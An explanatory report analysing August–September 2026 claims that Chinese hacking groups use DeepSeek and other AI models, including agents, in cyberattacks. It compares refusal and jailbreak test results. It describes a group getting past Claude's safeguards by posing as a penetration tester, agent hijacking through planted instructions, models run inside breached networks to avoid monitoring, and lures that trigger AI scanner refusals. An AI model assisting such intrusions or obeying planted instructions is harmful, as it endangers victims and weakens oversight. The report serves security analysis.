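# Reports that Chinese hackers use DeepSeek and other AI models with weak safeguards, August–September 2026

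## What Bloomberg reported and the terms needed to follow it

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose AI models, which write text and computer code, share its name. On 24 August 2026 the news agency Bloomberg reported that hacking groups tied to the Chinese state had built DeepSeek and similar models into their operations against targets abroad, and had more than doubled their attacks since. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) came out a few weeks before the first official talks between the United States and China devoted to AI in President Trump's second term. Several outlets carried the article, and NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reprints the text with only the headline changed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added an entry to its public log of AI incidents the same day, titled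 *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026).

The findings come from two private Taiwanese security companies, TeamT5 and CyCraft, not from a government agency. Only TeamT5 claims that groups Bloomberg calls "state-affiliated" more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for mundane tasks and to develop advanced malicious software. The article does not give the number of attacks before or after, or the dates compared, so a reader cannot tell whether attacks rose from four to nine or from four hundred to nine hundred.

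"State-affiliated" is a judgement, because hackers who work for a government or with its backing don't usually disclose the connection, and researchers have to infer it. This is called attribution. Researchers do it largely by looking for the same malicious program, rented servers and type of victim across several break-ins, until they are willing to give the pattern a name and suggest a likely employer. Bloomberg's story also depends on identifying which AI model the hackers used, which is often harder. Code written with one model's help can look much like code written with another's, so investigators are making an educated guess unless they find clear evidence, such as a program that names the model it calls. The researchers told Bloomberg that they could not always identify the model.

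### TeamT5

Most of the story rests on TeamT5, a threat-intelligence firm, meaning a private company that tracks hackers and sells or publishes what it finds. When the Japanese trading house ITOCHU invested in TeamT5 in 2022, it described the firm as a Taipei company founded in 2014 with about 90 employees. At the time, TeamT5 provided threat intelligence, hunted for intruders inside customers' networks, and helped customers after break-ins. Its exhibitor entry for CYBERSEC, a Taiwanese security trade show, lists clients in Taiwan, Japan and the United States, including government agencies, financial businesses, telecom operators and electronics manufacturers. TeamT5 credits its knowledge of the region partly to Taiwan's location and to its staff's command of the languages.

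TeamT5 has done this work for some time, and Beijing has probably noticed. The Register's *Meet TeamT5, the Taiwanese infosec outfit taking on Beijing* (2023) reports that in September 2021 someone planted a fake news report accusing the company of running phishing attacks on Japan's government and technology firms. Poor Japanese gave the fake away, and The Register thought the culprit was probably Chinese. According to the same profile, about 35 percent of the attacks that TeamT5's researchers saw were against Taiwan, with the rest in countries such as Japan, South Korea, India and the United States, and 40 percent of the firm's clients were outside Taiwan.

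A firm in TeamT5's position sees a good deal of Chinese hacking that an American or European company would miss. It also earns its living from customers who fear Chinese hackers, and it works from an island that Beijing claims. This doesn't make its findings false, but the people who obtained the evidence, matched it to groups and counted the attacks all work for TeamT5, and Bloomberg names no outsider who repeated any of those steps. TeamT5 can also count only the attacks it sees. In the cases it described to Bloomberg, every victim whose nationality the article gives is Taiwanese.

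### Open-weight models, hosted models and safeguards

Bloomberg, like most of the press, calls DeepSeek's models open-source, but "open-weight" is more exact. Training an AI model sets a very large number of values, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model produces from a given input. DeepSeek publishes these weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download them, run the model without the company's permission, and train it further to change its behavior.

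OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, are hosted, meaning the weights stay on machines the provider controls. A user with an account sends requests over the internet and receives answers. The provider can see how people use the model and can cut off their access.

DeepSeek offers its models both as downloads and through its own hosted service. Bloomberg's article leaves it unclear which the hackers used. This matters because a group using the hosted service leaves records on DeepSeek's servers, and the company could read them and close the account. If the group runs a downloaded copy on its own computers, there are no such records and no account to close.

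Safeguards, which quoted sources often call "guardrails", are measures that limit harmful use of a model. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, such as writing malicious software. Anyone who has a copy of the weights also has these refusals, but can remove them with further training. Other safeguards come from the provider, whose staff and software monitor accounts for signs of abuse. These apply only when the provider hosts the model. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, told Bloomberg that DeepSeek's guardrails are very low, and researchers cited this and the low cost of running the model as reasons Chinese hackers favour it. The article does not specify whether they meant refusals, monitoring or both.

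### Four groups at different stages of an attack

A break-in at a company usually happens in stages. Hackers begin with reconnaissance, in which they look for weak points by learning which of the company's machines face the internet, what software they run, and which look neglected. To get inside, they may then use an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The first machine they reach is seldom the one they want, so they spread to others on the same network until they reach the mail or files they came for. Security people call this lateral movement.

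According to TeamT5, hackers now use DeepSeek and a mix of other open models in more than one of these stages, including reconnaissance and exploit development. The firm told Bloomberg that in recent months it had obtained scripts and logs showing hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. A script is a short program, often one that links other programs together, and a log is a record that software keeps of its own activity. They are a good kind of evidence because a script can contain the instruction that sends a request to a model. It is not public how TeamT5 obtained them or which group used which script.

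In the reconnaissance case, a group that TeamT5 calls Teleboyi used AI to collect 1,000 IP addresses, the numbers machines use to find one another on the internet, and to map a company's domains, the names under which its websites, mail and other services sit. Ordinary software has done this for decades, so the case is a good example of the mundane tasks in TeamT5's claim. Which model Teleboyi used is a little uncertain, because the text that NDTV carried says only "the platform", and the sentence before it concerns a different group and a model that was only "likely" DeepSeek. The article does not name the company or mention whether a break-in followed. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malicious software and the groups that use it, has an entry titled *Teleboyi* that describes the group more cautiously than Bloomberg does. The entry calls it "reportedly based in China", associates it with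 PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers remotely, and does not mention a government employer.

Bloomberg reports that Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to create exploits. It names the model without hedging in this case, but gives almost no other detail. It doesn't say whether the flaws were already public, which matters because writing an exploit for a flaw that others have described in detail is much easier than finding a new one and exploiting it. Bloomberg also doesn't say whether the code worked or whom the group used it against, and it gives no other name for Grimfengxi that would help a reader look up the group's record.

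Researchers know Huapi well but know little about the AI model it used. The group attacked the email system of a Taiwanese company with the help of a Chinese model that TeamT5's researchers judged was likely DeepSeek. Huapi is also known as BlackTech. *Cyber Espionage Tradecraft in the Real World*, a joint report by TeamT5 and the Japanese company Macnica Networks on espionage in the second half of 2019, has a chapter on "BlackTech (Huapi)", and Malpedia's *BlackTech* lists Huapi as an alias. MITRE ATT&CK's *BlackTech* (2020), an entry in the American research organisation MITRE's widely used reference on hacking groups, describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that has targeted organisations in Taiwan, Japan, Hong Kong and the United States since at least 2013. Its victims have included media, construction, engineering, electronics and financial companies. Malpedia adds that the group's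 likely purpose is to steal technology.

So Huapi was breaking into Taiwanese companies roughly a decade before it had DeepSeek to help. This fits the researchers' general account to Bloomberg, that experienced hackers are using fairly modest AI to do more of what they already do. Bloomberg does not report what the model contributed to the attack on the email system. It may have written the exploit, drafted a deceptive message, or only tidied up a script. Bloomberg also does not report whether the attackers read any mail.

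### Slime22, and what an agent is

TeamT5's fourth case involves an American AI tool and no Chinese model. A group called Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company and then used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for lateral movement inside the victim's systems.

Claude Code is an agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, with little or no human direction. Someone who asks a chatbot for code gets text back and has to run it, check the result and return with the next question. An agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command itself. An agent framework is the layer of software that makes a model an agent by connecting it to tools and to some form of memory. Users can swap the model inside a framework for another, often with little trouble.

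Slime22 had already breached the company when it brought in the agent. The hackers set up their own copy of Kali, a well-known collection of programs for penetration testing, in which testers break into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. They then asked Claude to move through the company's systems. Claude's safeguards should have stopped this, but the hackers got past them by posing as an engineer doing a penetration test. Bloomberg names Claude without qualification, but the article does not specify what evidence TeamT5 has for this case, since the remark about scripts and logs concerns DeepSeek. Nor does it state that Slime22 works for the Chinese state. How far the group spread and what it took are also unknown. Anthropic blocks its services from Chinese-controlled companies, and the article does not explain how the group got access.

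CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026), a trade summary of 26 August, also describes an operator who used DeepSeek in an agent framework. It lists the case right after TeamT5's four groups, as though it came from the same research, but Bloomberg's article doesn't mention it. The operator, known as knaithe and KnYuan, first tried Claude Code and OpenAI's models, but their safeguards blocked the requests and the attempts ended with a disabled account. The operator then ran DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that imposed no restrictions of its own. By CybersecAsia's account, the model looked for weak points, fetched publicly available exploit code and launched attacks with minimal human involvement. It targeted more than 460 systems and breached at least three organisations through a flaw in a Citrix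 networking product. Although the summary's headline refers to state-linked groups, it gives no evidence that this operator has ties to the state.

Before Bloomberg's article, Poireault (2026) reported on 31 July, in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, that a Chinese-speaking hacker was using DeepSeek's models to direct attacks on Asian organisations. Bloomberg also mentions Anthropic's 2025 announcement that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code in attacks on 30 organisations, which the company called the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. TeamT5 does not claim that Teleboyi, Grimfengxi or Huapi operated with so little human involvement, and its accounts of all three are compatible with a person doing the hacking and occasionally consulting a model.

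### CyCraft's screenshots

Researchers at the second firm, CyCraft, came across a publicly accessible shared drive containing thousands of Chinese-language screenshots, some from as late as February 2026. The screenshots document the daily work of a startup of about ten people that developed and sold hacking tools. The company charged between 300,000 and 500,000 yuan (roughly $44,500 to $74,000) for its software. The article does not make clear whether that was a one-time price or a subscription. At least four hacking groups, each running its own campaigns, were customers.

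The startup also did some hacking, or at least took part in it. CyCraft told Bloomberg that the startup used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The hackers had broken into an employee's computer and copied the database where Signal, an encrypted messaging app, stores messages locally. They then asked ChatGPT for help with a software module meant to decrypt the database.

This case has the best evidence of any in the article because Bloomberg's journalists looked at the screenshots. Bloomberg does not report that they also examined TeamT5's scripts and logs. There is also little doubt about which model was used, since the screenshots show the consultation with the chatbot. The screenshots could be forged, and it is somewhat suspicious that a hacking company left the drive open to the whole internet, but forging thousands of routine work images would take a lot of work. Bloomberg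 does not report whether the module worked or whether anyone read the employee's messages, and it does not name the think tank or the startup.

The link to the Chinese state is looser here than in TeamT5's cases because it runs through a customer. Activity connected with one of the four groups overlaps with operations that researchers have linked to a group called Mustang Panda. According to the US Justice Department, Beijing supports Mustang Panda. This is the only official judgement in the article that supports a finding, and it concerns the group's backing, not AI. IBM's *Trapping a Mustang Panda* (2026) also describes a China-aligned, state-sponsored espionage group, which was active in the middle of 2026 and which IBM calls ITG27. MITRE ATT&CK's *Mustang Panda* lists many more labels, including Earth Preta, Camaro Dragon and Twill Typhoon. Each security firm names the activity it sees,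 so nobody can be sure that two firms' labels cover exactly the same group.

Analysts often connect two operations because the same tools appear in both, but a company that sells the same software to several customers can make groups look connected when they may have nothing else in common. If the overlap with Mustang Panda consists of shared tools, it is weak evidence that Mustang Panda was the customer. Shared servers or a shared list of victims would be much stronger evidence. Bloomberg does not specify what the overlap consists of.

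Although the story is about DeepSeek, its best-documented case involves ChatGPT. Counting Slime22, two of its five cases involve hosted American models whose safeguards are much stricter on paper.

### Who commented, and what September added

DeepSeek, the Chinese embassy in Washington and the foreign ministry in Beijing did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and Anthropic did not answer questions. Only OpenAI replied, and its spokesperson spoke in general terms about the company's commitment to preventing and disrupting abuse of its models. Anthropic's answers would have been useful because, as the provider of a hosted model, it has account records that could confirm or refute TeamT5's account of Slime22. DeepSeek could do the same for the other groups if they used its hosted service.

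In September, more findings came from American companies that make AI models. Google said that Chinese hackers were putting AI on the networks they had breached, which helped them stay hidden, as International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reported on 9 September. Google also said that some hackers had moved beyond chatbot prompts and were building automated systems that could carry out large parts of an intrusion. A day later, Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, summarised a report from Anthropic on operations the company had disrupted. They included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a workshop run by Chinese undergraduates to produce exploits. Otto's theme is that AI has worn away the advantage in skill that state-affiliated groups used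 to have over people like these students.

That month, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a warning about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the agencies accused China-based AI companies of doing this to leading American models. Because the accusation is about AI companies copying models, it isn't official support for TeamT5's account of what hackers do with DeepSeek.

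## The case that weak safeguards draw hackers to DeepSeek

Charles Li of TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". Li added, in the text that NDTV carried, that Western models are "highly sought-after" but their guardrails are much stricter and "require a lot more effort to bypass". Li is claiming that DeepSeek is good enough for the work and easier to misuse, not that hackers can't misuse Claude or ChatGPT.

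Refusals and account bans matter more to hackers who automate their work than to those who occasionally ask a chatbot for help. Someone who types a question and gets a refusal can reword it in a minute. An agent working through a long list of machines overnight may send a model hundreds of requests, and one refusal can stall the job until a person notices. Losing an account is worse, because the group needs a new one and the provider keeps a record of what the old one did. If TeamT5 is right that these groups now give AI models routine work in bulk, they have a good reason to prefer a model that rarely refuses, even when a stricter model would do each task somewhat better.

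Western analysts were making similar arguments well before Bloomberg's article. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that DeepSeek gave up protections for speed while Western companies worked on security, and that this increased the potential for misuse. It also acknowledges that criminals and spies had already misused models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to streamline attacks. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers*, predicted that DeepSeek would give Chinese espionage groups "their own indigenous capabilities". Uren's argument is different because a capable model made in China would be useful to these groups even if it refused requests as often as Claude does.

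### Refusals, filters and account bans

Developers limit misuse in several layers, and DeepSeek's hosted service and its downloadable weights don't have the same ones.

The innermost layer is the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer instils it by rewarding the model for declining them, but whether the model refuses depends a good deal on how the user words the request. A jailbreak words or frames a request so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse.

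A provider can put filters around the model. These are separate programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that check what the user sends and what the model writes back. A filter can block an exchange even when the model would have answered. Monitoring an account over days or weeks catches misuse that a filter misses, because a request to list a company's mail servers looks innocent on its own but much less so after fifty similar requests.

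Anthropic and OpenAI can apply all of this to their hosted models. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek has only the trained refusals, which its user can remove, and a hacking group has no reason to add filters. DeepSeek can filter and monitor its own hosted service, as its American rivals do with theirs. The evidence on how well it does so comes from outsiders, who have tested the service or found records of a hacker using it.

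### How often DeepSeek refuses

The most widely quoted measurements come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests American and foreign models. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 sets of tests ranging from mathematics to security. When CAISI's testers sent overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

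TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, with public jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers to requests about phishing, malicious software and other restricted uses in 95 to 100 percent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models. It also reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights rather than through the companies' own services. That is very unlikely for GPT-5 and Opus 4, because their makers don't publish the weights. The DeepSeek figures therefore describe a downloaded model without a provider's filters, while some of the American figures may reflect the effect of such filters.

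This gap is large, and different test conditions probably don't explain all of it. But the 94 percent is the rate after a jailbreak, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek's models help with attacks when someone simply asks. DeepSeek has also released a new generation of models since then, and Bloomberg's article doesn't specify which version the hackers used.

In May 2026 *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) independently tested a newer-generation model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The model refused every direct harmful request, but between 98 and 100 percent of the researchers' attempts to get round the refusals succeeded. They used DeepSeek's official API, which lets other programs send requests to its hosted service. Any filters there did not stop them. The paper gives no figures for an American model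 under the same attacks, so its result can't be set beside CAISI's as a second measurement of the gap. It does clarify what "very low" can reasonably mean. DeepSeek's refusals work on people who make no effort to avoid them, but a professional hacking group would probably make that effort.

DeepSeek seems to have reached a compatible conclusion about its older models. Longterm Wiki reproduces a machine-written summary of a news story about DeepSeek's own evaluation. According to the summary, the evaluation found that open models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were the most vulnerable. The summary is weak evidence for the details, but a company has little to gain from inventing a weakness in its own product.

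An official test roughly supports the other half of Li's description, "relatively powerful". CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI estimated from a sample that V4 Pro would solve 32 percent of a set of hard hacking exercises, level with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini and well below GPT-5.5's 71 percent. The published evaluation covers ability and cost but has no results on refusals, so CAISI's headline figures for DeepSeek's safeguards are still those from 2025.

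### Requests that do not sound malicious

Tests of two other Chinese models in July 2026 show why a refusal rate can be misleading. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave the open-weight model 30 requests for help with attacks, each clearly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. They then repeated the requests using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

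The testers also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks to carry out as an agent. In each, it received a version of a web browser component with a known flaw and had to build the most powerful exploit it could, using up to 300 messages. It never refused. The tasks included no stated malicious purpose, and security researchers do the same work for legitimate reasons. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with offensive work when the request isn't overtly malicious.

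An experienced hacker doesn't have to reveal a malicious purpose. Slime22 reportedly got Claude's help by posing as an engineer on a penetration test. So a model can refuse nearly every plainly criminal request on a list and still be useful to a competent intruder. For the groups in Bloomberg's story, a more useful measurement would be how long each model keeps working on a task whose malicious purpose is not stated before it stops or the provider steps in.

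CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included DeepSeek V4 for comparison. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated, which puts DeepSeek V4 on the weaker side. The set-up favoured the American models, which CAISI tested with their providers' filters switched on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with nothing added, as someone who had downloaded them would. The comparison therefore fairly reflects what a hacker would encounter, but it is a poor measure of how carefully each company trained its model to refuse. CAISI warned that tests through DeepSeek's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. It also left the trained refusals in place, so its results show how easily people can misuse these models through wording alone. Someone willing to alter the weights would find it easier still.

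Two weeks later CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations, so DeepSeek is not the only Chinese model that will attempt such work. K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 at both. The evaluators had switched off the filters on the American models to measure the models' full ability, so this evaluation can't be used to compare refusals across countries.

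### The claim that DeepSeek is 12 times likelier to follow malicious instructions

People who make this argument often cite another figure from CAISI's 2025 evaluation, although it measures something else. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report on Chinese AI. *Red Lines* states in its executive summary that agents based on DeepSeek are "12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. Most readers would take this to mean that DeepSeek is 12 times as willing to do what a criminal asks.

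CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions "designed to derail them from user tasks". CAISI calls this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. The user is the victim of an attacker who plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's messages, one of which tells it to send the user's password to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the attacker has hijacked it. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

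CAISI's earlier hijacking tests have the same structure, in which the user assigns a legitimate task and the data contains hidden hostile text from a third party. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) kept the words about derailing agents from user tasks when it covered the evaluation in October 2025, but Remler's summary eight months later left them out.

So the figure measures a danger to people who use DeepSeek, including the hackers. An easily hijacked agent is, if anything, a drawback for an intruder, because a defender could in principle leave text on a network that misdirects the agent. The figure might be indirect evidence that DeepSeek spent less effort on safety training in general, but it doesn't measure how readily its models obey a malicious user.

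The jailbreak result does measure willingness to help criminals, and 94 percent happens to be about 12 times 8 percent. Remler could have correctly written that DeepSeek's most secure model was about 12 times as likely as the American ones to answer an overtly malicious request under a common jailbreak. The mistake therefore hardly changes the size of the gap. It matters more for anyone who cites both the 12-times figure and the jailbreak result as evidence of willingness to help criminals, because only the jailbreak result measures that.

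Weak safeguards are also a smaller part of Remler's argument than the figure suggests. Remler accepts that some of the risks come with any capable AI system that lacks adequate safeguards, but holds that the most significant ones come from the Chinese party-state that shapes and uses these systems. Remler also wants Washington to judge Chinese models by what they can already do. Because Remler thinks rankings against American models breed complacency or defeatism, a ratio comparing DeepSeek with its American rivals is an odd statistic to lead with.

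### The hacker who tried several models

One investigation comes close to observing what a hacker does after a model refuses a request, which laboratory tests can't show. Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an operator known as knaithe and KnYuan, whom it describes as an opportunistic hacker in Zhuhai, China. The operator's agent accidentally exposed its whole workspace to the internet, including settings and records for several AI tools.

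Press accounts of what the researchers found there differ widely. In *DeepSeek y los hackers de Xi Jinping*, an article for the Spanish-language news site Infobae, Perez Izquierdo (2026) writes that Claude and OpenAI's programming agent Codex refused similar offensive tasks when tested under the same parameters, while DeepSeek carried them out. If so, this would be very good evidence for Li's view, because only the model would differ. But Poireault describes only limited use and testing of the American tools by the hacker.

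Poireault's version is the accurate one. Unit 42 did not test these models itself, and its researchers found no such test in the operator's files. The ten entries in the Claude Code history, spread over three sessions, are checks on the model setting, connection tests and one request to install software. The operator apparently never asked Claude to attack anything, so Claude had nothing to refuse. CybersecAsia's claim that both American companies' safeguards blocked the operator is therefore right about OpenAI at most.

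The evidence about OpenAI is better. The company confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. It also confirmed that, before Unit 42 shared any information, its systems had flagged and disabled an account because of continued attempts. It believes the account was linked to the campaign. The operator's requests are unknown because settings on the operator's machine kept Codex from saving its conversations there.

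The files also contain weak evidence against this case. The operator had given Codex full access to folders used for developing exploits, and Unit 42 thought it notable that these folders matched the campaigns that succeeded. The researchers could not verify that Codex did any work in them. If it did, the stricter model may have contributed to the successful break-ins, which the operator carried out by hand. DeepSeek ran the automated attempts that failed.

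The operator used DeepSeek through the company's own API, so DeepSeek could have seen the activity. Unit 42 does not report that DeepSeek refused a request or closed the account. In the May 2026 session that the researchers recovered, the model moved from one target to the next after a single instruction. The agent framework included an add-on for getting around refusals, but it isn't clear whether the operator needed it. By contrast, the operator used a third-party relay for Claude and Codex to make the requests harder to trace. Using an American model may therefore take a hacker in China extra effort even before the model refuses anything.

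Unit 42 concludes that hackers follow the path of least resistance. The researchers think the American providers' controls "likely limited" how useful those models were for autonomous attacks, and that this likely led the operator to the most permissive model. They also describe the operator's light use of American tools as consistent with someone surveying the market, and the files fit both explanations. The operator had also set up four other Chinese models, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, but barely used the tool that ran them. Unit 42 does not report that any of these refused a request, so the operator probably chose DeepSeek over them for some other reason.

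### From refusal rates to a hacker's choice

CAISI's 2025 figures are good evidence that DeepSeek's models complied with malicious requests far more often than American models did, and the test of V4 Pro suggests that the weakness persisted. But hackers may prefer DeepSeek to Claude and ChatGPT for other reasons. It costs little to run, anyone can download and alter it, and users in China can reach it without a relay. The researchers who spoke to Bloomberg also attributed its popularity to its high performance and the ability to customise it. A group that chose DeepSeek for any of these reasons would leave the same scripts and logs as a group that chose it for its weak safeguards.

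Kimi K3 seems a useful comparison because its safeguards also failed to stop offensive work, and TeamT5 considers it more powerful than DeepSeek. If hackers chose models only for their power and weak safeguards, they should have moved to K3. The researchers told Bloomberg that they had not yet recorded an incident involving K3, which they attributed to its running cost rather than its safeguards. But K3 had been out for less than six weeks when the article appeared, so hackers may not have had time to adopt it, or researchers may not have had time to detect its use.

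Better evidence would be a record of a group that took a task to another model after one refused it. OpenAI's account of the Zhuhai operator comes closest, but Unit 42 does not establish whether the operator settled on DeepSeek before or after the refusals.

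## The case that low cost and open weights matter more than refusals

A hacking group that could get around any model's refusals would still have to pay for computing and leave records with any company that ran the model for it. If DeepSeek's main attractions are its low running cost and the ease of customising it, stricter safeguards would drive away few Chinese hackers, because they could download the model, run it privately and train it not to refuse.

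### What a reconnaissance job costs

TeamT5's researchers think Kimi K3 costs too much for hackers to run. They gave no prices in the text NDTV carried, but rough arithmetic shows when price would deter a hacking group.

Providers of hosted models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and quote prices per million tokens. They tend to charge less for input tokens, which are sent to the model, than for output tokens, which it generates. An agent uses far more input than output because the framework resends the model's instructions and the results so far with each request.

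Suppose an agent works through 1,000 IP addresses, the number that Teleboyi collected, and makes 20 requests per address. If it reads an average of 5,000 tokens and writes 500 per request, it will read 100 million tokens and write 10 million in total. At an assumed price of $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written, the job would cost $70. On a model ten times as expensive, it would cost $700. These are round figures for illustration, not the prices of DeepSeek, K3 or any American model. At real prices, the cost would be 100 times the price per million tokens read plus 10 times the price per million written.

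The extra $630 would matter little to a professional group. Customers of the startup that CyCraft investigated paid at least $44,500 for its hacking software, which would cover more than 60 of these jobs even on the expensive model. Price starts to matter for a group that runs such a job every day, which would cost about $26,000 a year on the cheap model and $256,000 on the expensive one. TeamT5's explanation is therefore plausible for groups that give AI routine work in bulk, but rather weak for a group that uses a model occasionally.

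The costs are different for a group that runs its own copy. It has to buy or rent processors with enough memory to hold the whole model, and it pays for them no matter how much it uses the model. More capable models tend to be larger, so a group may be able to afford the hardware for one of DeepSeek's models but not for K3. This may be what the researchers meant by "expensive to run", but Bloomberg's article doesn't specify.

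Some hackers don't pay for the models they use. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) describes attackers who run AI models on other people's accounts. They have left victims with hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud bills, and underground markets trade in the logins. Attackers have little reason to choose a cheap model when someone else is paying. If the groups that TeamT5 tracks rely much on stolen accounts, cost can't explain why K3 is missing from its records.

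Price alone does not favour DeepSeek over every American model. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on hard hacking exercises, and small models like this one are usually cheap. A hacker who could get similar work from either model at a similar price would need another reason to choose DeepSeek.

### What a downloaded copy changes

Hackers may choose open-weight models because they control the copies they download. If DeepSeek released a much stricter model tomorrow, the copies hackers already have would behave as before.

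Training the refusals out of a downloaded model takes some expertise and hardware, and careless training can make the model worse at other things, but it is far less work than building a model. A group has to do it only once, and can then copy the altered model to any number of machines or pass it on to people who couldn't have altered it themselves. The same method can teach a model to use a group's own tools, which may be part of what the researchers meant by customisation.

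DeepSeek's low refusal rate saves such a group some work at the start and doesn't matter much afterwards. CAISI's 94 percent figure would then measure how convenient the model is. Account bans don't matter to the group at all.

If hackers want control, they should also be using American models with public weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, regardless of what those models refuse. Hackers looking for weak refusals would instead choose DeepSeek over gpt-oss. TeamT5 told Bloomberg that hackers used other open models alongside DeepSeek, but Bloomberg didn't name them, so readers can't tell which explanation fits the evidence.

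The operator in Zhuhai whom Unit 42 studied used DeepSeek's own service, which meant giving up the privacy of a downloaded copy. Low cost or lax safeguards would explain that choice better than a desire for control. TeamT5's scripts could probably show whether the groups it tracks did the same, since a script that calls a model normally contains the model's address. Bloomberg's article doesn't report whether those addresses belonged to DeepSeek or to the hackers.

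### Google's report of 8 September

Google's researchers have found a group that does seem to want privacy. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026), a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, covers the second quarter of 2026. According to the security news site CyberInsider, its findings draw on break-ins that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated, Google's tracking of hacking groups, and activity that Google's platforms detected.

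The group is UNC6508, where "UNC" stands for "uncategorised". Google suspects it has ties to China. It has spent several years attacking academic, medical and military research institutions. According to Morris in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, Google has tracked it since 2023, and its North American targets have included proprietary AI research. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations.

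SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes "suspected activity" in which UNC6508 installed open-weight models inside cloud networks it had already breached. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* omits the word "suspected", but quotes Google as writing that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", including open models run locally. Neither account names the models, so the case supports the argument about open weights but adds no evidence about DeepSeek.

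Hackers who run AI models in breached clouds get their computing free, and no AI company can read their requests. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) says the hackers use victims' computing power while reducing outside monitoring. But a large model keeps expensive processors busy, which should show up in the victim's usage records and perhaps in its bill. CyberInsider's advice to defenders includes watching for unusual computing activity. The job of catching the hackers therefore falls to the victim, such as a hospital or university laboratory, which may not employ people to look for abuse as an AI company does.

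The most widely repeated finding in Google's report, about the speed of attacks, is easy to misread. Morris writes that some campaigns now take less than six hours, in an article whose headline is about Chinese hackers, but the campaign that SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider both describe was run by an attacker Google suspects was after money. This attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to set up a team of agents. The agents looked for weak points elsewhere, collected login details and handled errors without an operator, compromising thousands of third-party credentials. Google's researchers thought the speed had changed but the techniques were familiar. Neither account names the chatbot, so the case can't be used to argue that either open-weight or hosted models are the greater danger.

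Google also found an exposed server with a dashboard that could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. CyberInsider treats this as separate from the six-hour campaign. SiliconANGLE reports that in another case, in April, an attacker used an exposed access token to set up powerful processors at a victim's expense. Both cases suggest that people can get AI without paying for it.

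Much of the rest of the report is unrelated to China. A criminal group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in software that programmers share, and hid its credential-stealing program among files that AI coding tools normally create. Other attackers stole companies' AI models and threatened to publish them. Iranian hackers used Gemini to make realistic fake images of people. Google also reported regular campaigns to distil its models.

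Criminals put extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons in some malicious files, probably so that AI security scanners would refuse to read the files and miss the harmful code. So a model that refuses more readily isn't always safer for the people relying on it.

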